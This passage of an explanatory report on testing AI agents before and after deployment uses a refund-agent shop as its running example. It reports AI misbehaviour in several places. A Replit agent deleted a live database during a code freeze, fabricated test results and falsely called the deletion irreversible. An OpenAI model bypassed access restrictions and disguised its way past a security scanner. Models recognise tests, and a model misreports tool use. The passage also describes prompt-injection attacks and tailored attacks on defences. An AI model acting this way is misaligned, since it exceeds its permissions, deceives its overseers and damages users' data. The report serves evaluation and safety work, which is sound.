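That estimate assumes that faults occur independently, but a search service may fail for several hours and then work for weeks. A second search usually succeeds when 10% of searches fail at random, but not during an outage, so the agent would recover less often than estimated. The test also doesn't reproduce the failure in the original refund run, where the search returned a page that looked valid but was out of date. To test for that, the shop has to put last year's policy into the search results.

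### Missing information, long runs and heavy load

When a tester removes information, the correct outcome may change. If the current policy is missing and nothing else gives the fee, the agent should pass the case to an employee. A checker that still requires an $85 refund would pass an agent that guessed the amount and fail one that correctly referred the case. The same applies when two current policies contradict each other. In the earlier experiments with unsolvable tasks, models declined more readily when constraints conflicted than when information was missing, so a developer should test the two conditions separately.

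To test how an agent handles long runs, the tester keeps the task the same and adds earlier conversation or unrelated work before it, as in the 50-session memory experiment described earlier. Short tests can miss serious problems. Rabanser and colleagues recall that in 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after the chatbot became hostile or declared affection for users in long exchanges.

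Heavy load mainly tests the harness, which has to wait, retry and stay within each service's limits. The condition closest to heavy load in *ReliabilityBench* is a tool that rejects calls because there have been too many. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with this fault and in 79 of 80 when tools timed out. Chance could easily explain the four-run difference, though the paper reports that agents tended to abandon the task after a rejection instead of trying again later.

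Load can also affect the connection to the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a test called AgentChaos that injects faults into this connection, with reported drops in success of up to 50 points. An injected error message does not reproduce every problem that occurs in a busy system, such as two agents changing the same order at once. To test for that, the shop would have to run many agents together on a copy of its systems.

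### Hostile instructions in retrieved text

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a product review. The attack can work because the model receives instructions and retrieved text in the same context window. To test whether an agent is vulnerable, the developer gives it an ordinary request and plants the attacker's text in one of the tool results. A checker then determines whether the agent did what the attacker wanted and whether it completed the user's request.

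Both results matter when judging a defence. An agent that refuses to read any retrieved text is immune to these attacks, but it can't look up the refund policy.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) established this design with 97 tasks in areas such as e-mail, banking and travel, and 629 security tests. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents of the time in less than 25% of cases, and adding a separate detector of injected instructions lowered the success rate to 8%. These figures are out of date because both models and attacks have changed.

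A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is also weak evidence of safety, because real attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar manipulation. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A shop should therefore also limit what a deceived agent can do, for example by having ordinary code reject any refund that does not go to the original payment method.

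Fault tests and attack tests do not replace each other. The twelve measures of Rabanser and colleagues do not cover attacks. A detector that looks for hidden instructions would not catch the altered results in *When Tools Silently Lie*, because those contain wrong data but no instructions.

### Simulated tools and users

Like replays, stress tests usually need simulated tools. The easiest kind to build is a language model that invents the tool's responses. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach under the name ToolEmu. People who reviewed the failures it found judged that 68.8% would also be failures in the real world. So ToolEmu was useful for finding possible dangers quickly, but almost a third of its findings were unreliable. The review covered only failures that ToolEmu produced, so it did not measure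 how many real failures were missed.

Recorded responses are more faithful but cover only calls that somebody has already made. *RITE* returns the recorded response where it has one and sends any other valid call to the live tool. A program that behaves like the real tool can respond to new calls, but only in ways its developers anticipated.

Testing agents with simplified tools can hide what they are able to do. Kaynar and colleagues used real file permissions in their tests. When they let an agent change the permissions on files it could not read, DeepSeek V4's success on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. A simulated tool that always returns "permission denied" would not have revealed this ability, or the safety problem that an agent may use it to gain access it was not supposed to have.

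Simulated users have similar limits. A stress test has to control everything they say in the conversation. Rabanser and colleagues did this by telling the simulated customer to keep using the new style after a reworded first message. A simulated customer may also be more helpful than a real one, as in the experiment with split-up instructions, because a real customer may misunderstand a question or leave.

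### Are injected faults too artificial?

Injected faults can be easier or harder to handle than natural ones, as they were in the benchmarks for failure attribution. They can also match what a detector checks too closely. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that caught all 50 injected failures in one test. The researchers had created these failures by removing the tools whose use the detector checks, and they acknowledge that the result follows from this design.

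The problems that such tests imitate also occur in practice. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of an existing collection of tools for scientific work, describes calls that succeed but return results without details such as the organism to which a finding applies, so the agent can misinterpret them. *Same Error, Different Recovery* mentions MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses live services, where agents encounter real rate limits and format errors instead of injected ones. Live services make a test more realistic but harder to repeat, because the same fault may not occur twice.

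Faults from a company's own logs combine some of the advantages of both. The shop could collect failed tool calls from earlier runs, along with the exact results, their times and whether a retry worked, then return the same results at the corresponding points of a test. This would preserve the real wording of the errors, their frequency and their tendency to occur together. *RITE* does this only partly. Its inputs come from production logs and its workflows were in use, but the researchers constructed the wrong values themselves.

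Logs reliably record timeouts, but they mark silent errors only after somebody has found them. A stress test based on unreviewed logs would therefore contain mostly open failures, which agents already handle best. The shop would have to add the outdated policy page itself, after the bookkeeper had traced the missing $15 to it. It would also have to invent faults that have not happened yet, such as an error in a payment tool it plans to introduce next month.

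## Do tests before deployment predict behaviour in use?

Few published studies compare test results with later behaviour in use. The most detailed, on ChatGPT, suggests that tests predict behaviour best when they start from real conversations and closely reproduce the live system.

### Forecasts checked after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, GPT-5 graded the new model's replies to real users in the same way. The researchers fixed their forecast for GPT-5.4 before they looked at these results, but for three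 earlier models they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

The comparison covers kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them, were right in 7 of 13, about as often as random guesses would be.

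The forecasts predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, assuming that no rate would change was about as accurate overall. The forecasts were closer than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. They are therefore most useful for warning a developer that a rate is about to change.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of this error to differences between their test software and the live system. Without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

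These results come from single replies in a chat, so they are weaker evidence about agents that make many tool calls. Williams and colleagues also simulated tools for Codex, using about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. At first, another model picked the simulated version as the real one in 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original run, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A small company is unlikely to have all of these.

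### Why results change after release

Users may ask for different things than testers do. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, warn that hand-written test prompts can be narrow or unrepresentative. Even if an agent behaves exactly as it did in the tests, its overall success rate depends on the mixture of requests:

success in use = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

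Here *w*ᵢ is the share of real requests of kind *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the agent's success rate on them. Suppose 90% of the shop's test requests are simple returns, on which the agent succeeds 98% of the time. In the other 10%, the customer says an employee has already promised a refund, and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. Its test score is 94.2%. If 30% of real customers mention such a promise, its success rate in use will be 86.6%. The shop can correct for this by measuring success separately for each kind of request and weighting the results by the shares in its real correspondence, but only for the kinds of request that its tests include.

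Tools, documents and models also change after release. The shop may publish a new returns policy, or the provider may replace the model. In the ChatGPT data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

The rule of three implies that some failures are too rare to show up in a test of a few hundred runs. Large developers have the same problem at a larger scale. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

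### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, so even realistic requests can give misleading results. Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 could tell the difference. They asked the model to read a finished run and say whether it came from a test. They searched the reasoning it wrote during the run for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. They also searched that reasoning for any discussion of how others oversee or grade the model's work.

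| Source of runs | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert pursuit of a goal) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating to get a high score | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
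| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The model often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Simulated use contained few of these signs because it started from real conversations.

In a broader comparison, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that models were less able to tell tests from real use. The study gave 12 models 413 runs from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every run. A run's score rose with the number of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC for separating the two kinds of run ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. One likely reason for the weaker result is that 145 of the real runs were agentic, mostly coding sessions, which can look more like tests than everyday chats do. The newest model in each of the three commercial families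 did best, so more recent models may be better still.

Such measurements also depend on which model wrote the real runs. In a separate experiment, all six models tested rated runs by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Differences between the models that wrote the runs explained 11% of the variation in scores. If the tests come from one model and the real conversations from another, comparing them will therefore partly measure writing style.

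It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding thoughts about being tested to models' reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the models took covert actions. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Both results can be right, because the first experiment altered the models' reasoning, while the second study concerned what models said on their own. The effect also varies in size and direction between models, so a developer cannot correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount.

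*A Calibrated Instrument*, citing a document by Anthropic, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and during real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) made this comparison for the model Beam and found similar rates, except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The report warns that a model's not mentioning a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested. In the table above, GPT-5.2 could identify every test for cheating when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of those runs.

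In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes whether an agent's suspicion that it is being tested comes from the task or from the test environment. A customer called "Test User 1" is a flaw in the environment, and the shop can easily remove it. A customer who demands a $50,000 refund might also make the agent suspicious, but if real customers make such demands, the agent would be equally suspicious in use and the test would still be representative.

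### How teams evaluate agents in use

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in regular or pilot use. They collected the data between April and November 2025. Human review was the most common way to check an agent's work. Of the 31 people who answered this question, 74% relied on experts, operators or users to verify outputs, 52% used a model judge and 42% used rules. Because so few people answered, the 95% interval for the 74% figure runs from about 57% to 86%.

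Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the agent and compare the results. Some had good reasons. One team adapted its voice agent to each client's tools and local way of speaking, so no single test set would fit. Two teams in regulated fields, which lack public data, spent months collecting and labelling examples.

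All the interviewed teams that used model judges combined them with human review. Some sent outputs with a low confidence score to an expert and also checked a random sample of those with a high score. The random sample can catch errors the judge made with high confidence, which would otherwise go unnoticed.

The survey also found that in 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A benchmark in which the agent works alone for 60 steps is a poor predictor of how such a system performs, because the person is part of the system. The team needs to test the agent and the reviewer together, and to measure how often the reviewer approves a wrong action.

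Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached users and recruited many participants through their own networks and events. They did not compare these agents with abandoned ones, so the survey describes teams' practices but does not show that those practices work.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system.

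The public evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. According to SFist (2025), they show that the agent had an instruction to present all proposed changes before making them. In its messages, the agent acknowledged that it had ignored this instruction and wrote that it had "panicked". That explanation is weak evidence of the cause because the model generated it after the event. The full input to the model before the deletion would be more useful because it would show whether the freeze was still in the context window.

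The AI Incident Database also lists fabricated test results and a false claim that the deletion was irreversible. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, the rollback function also restored databases. The engineer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and recovered the data.

To test for this failure, developers could give the agent a disposable database, announce a freeze and then present a problem that changing the database might solve. A checker would compare the database before and after each of many runs. In a second test, developers could delete some records and ask the agent whether they were recoverable. Removing the agent's write access during a freeze would be safer still.

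### OpenAI's persistent model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the second incident, which happened within the company and involved a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model was trying to improve a method for training a small language model, and it had been told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The public project's own instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the project's instructions, and after about an hour it found a way around the restrictions on outside access and published the result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen and used it.

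In another run, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model disguised the next one. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was avoiding the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step of a run can look acceptable even when no one would have approved the whole sequence.

The existing tests had missed these failures. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction. A test for the first failure would need conflicting instructions, a sealed copy of the outside service and enough time for repeated attempts, because the model would have passed a test that stopped after ten minutes.

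OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no counts and notes that the model did not always attempt the same action again, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

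### Releasing an agent in stages

Before the refund agent handles any money, the shop can run it alongside its employees. The agent receives real requests and proposes a refund, an employee deals with the customer as usual, and a program compares the two amounts. This tests the agent on the real mixture of requests without risk to customers, but employees also make mistakes, so someone has to examine the cases where the amounts differ. The method works less well for conversations, because if the agent would have asked a question that the employee did not, nobody knows what the customer would have answered.

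Pan and colleagues describe a permanent version of this arrangement. One agent investigates software incidents and writes reports for engineers, but it cannot change the live system.

Next, the shop can let the agent handle a small share of requests, such as 500 of its 10,000 monthly refunds (5%). If 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong, the shop will almost certainly see at least one error in the first month, and should expect about five instead of the hundred it would expect if the agent handled every refund. A failure that occurs once in 2,000 refunds has only about a 22% chance of appearing in that month, so monitoring has to continue after the full release.

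The shop should choose these customers at random. Many teams in Pan and colleagues' study released their agents to employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and experts are nearby. But employees may know which words the agent understands, so the agent can succeed more often with them than with customers.

A trial also has to last long enough for mistakes to show. Pan and colleagues mention language-model agents used in insurance whose errors show up only as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. An A/B test that ended after two weeks could favour the version that makes more of these errors.

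Limits on irreversible actions reduce the harm from failures that the tests miss. The teams in the study required human approval at critical steps, gave agents the same access rights as the user, or checked changes in a separate environment before applying them. The shop could also hold every refund for a day before paying it. However, people have to deal with the interruptions these limits cause. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary pauses.

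Teams can turn failures in use into regression tests. OpenAI reports that when its model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use, though the company gives no figures. A team can also check how well its tests predict failures by writing down the failure rate it expects before each release and later comparing it with the actual rate. If the two often differ, the tests need to change, even if the agent is doing well.

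### The decision to release

Test results sometimes stop a release. OpenAI had planned to introduce GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The model had done poorly in alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, for the findings that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent, a capability that OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.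 Averaging all the test scores could have hidden the poor alignment results.

A poor result in an alignment test is usually stronger evidence than a good one, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in use. But Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences.

Jackson approves of the decision but objects to a private company making it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most serious risks, an advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. All three are part of the company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company contains models in closed environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors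 them closely during internal use, and adds protection against misuse and misalignment when it releases them to the public.

OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with two new sets of rules for developers of advanced models, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A shop that builds a refund agent on somebody else's model still has to decide which results would stop its own release. For example, it could block the release if any payment goes to the wrong person, and remove the agent's access to payments if more than 2% of refunds are wrong during the limited release. The shop should set these limits before it runs the tests, so that it cannot adjust them to fit the results.
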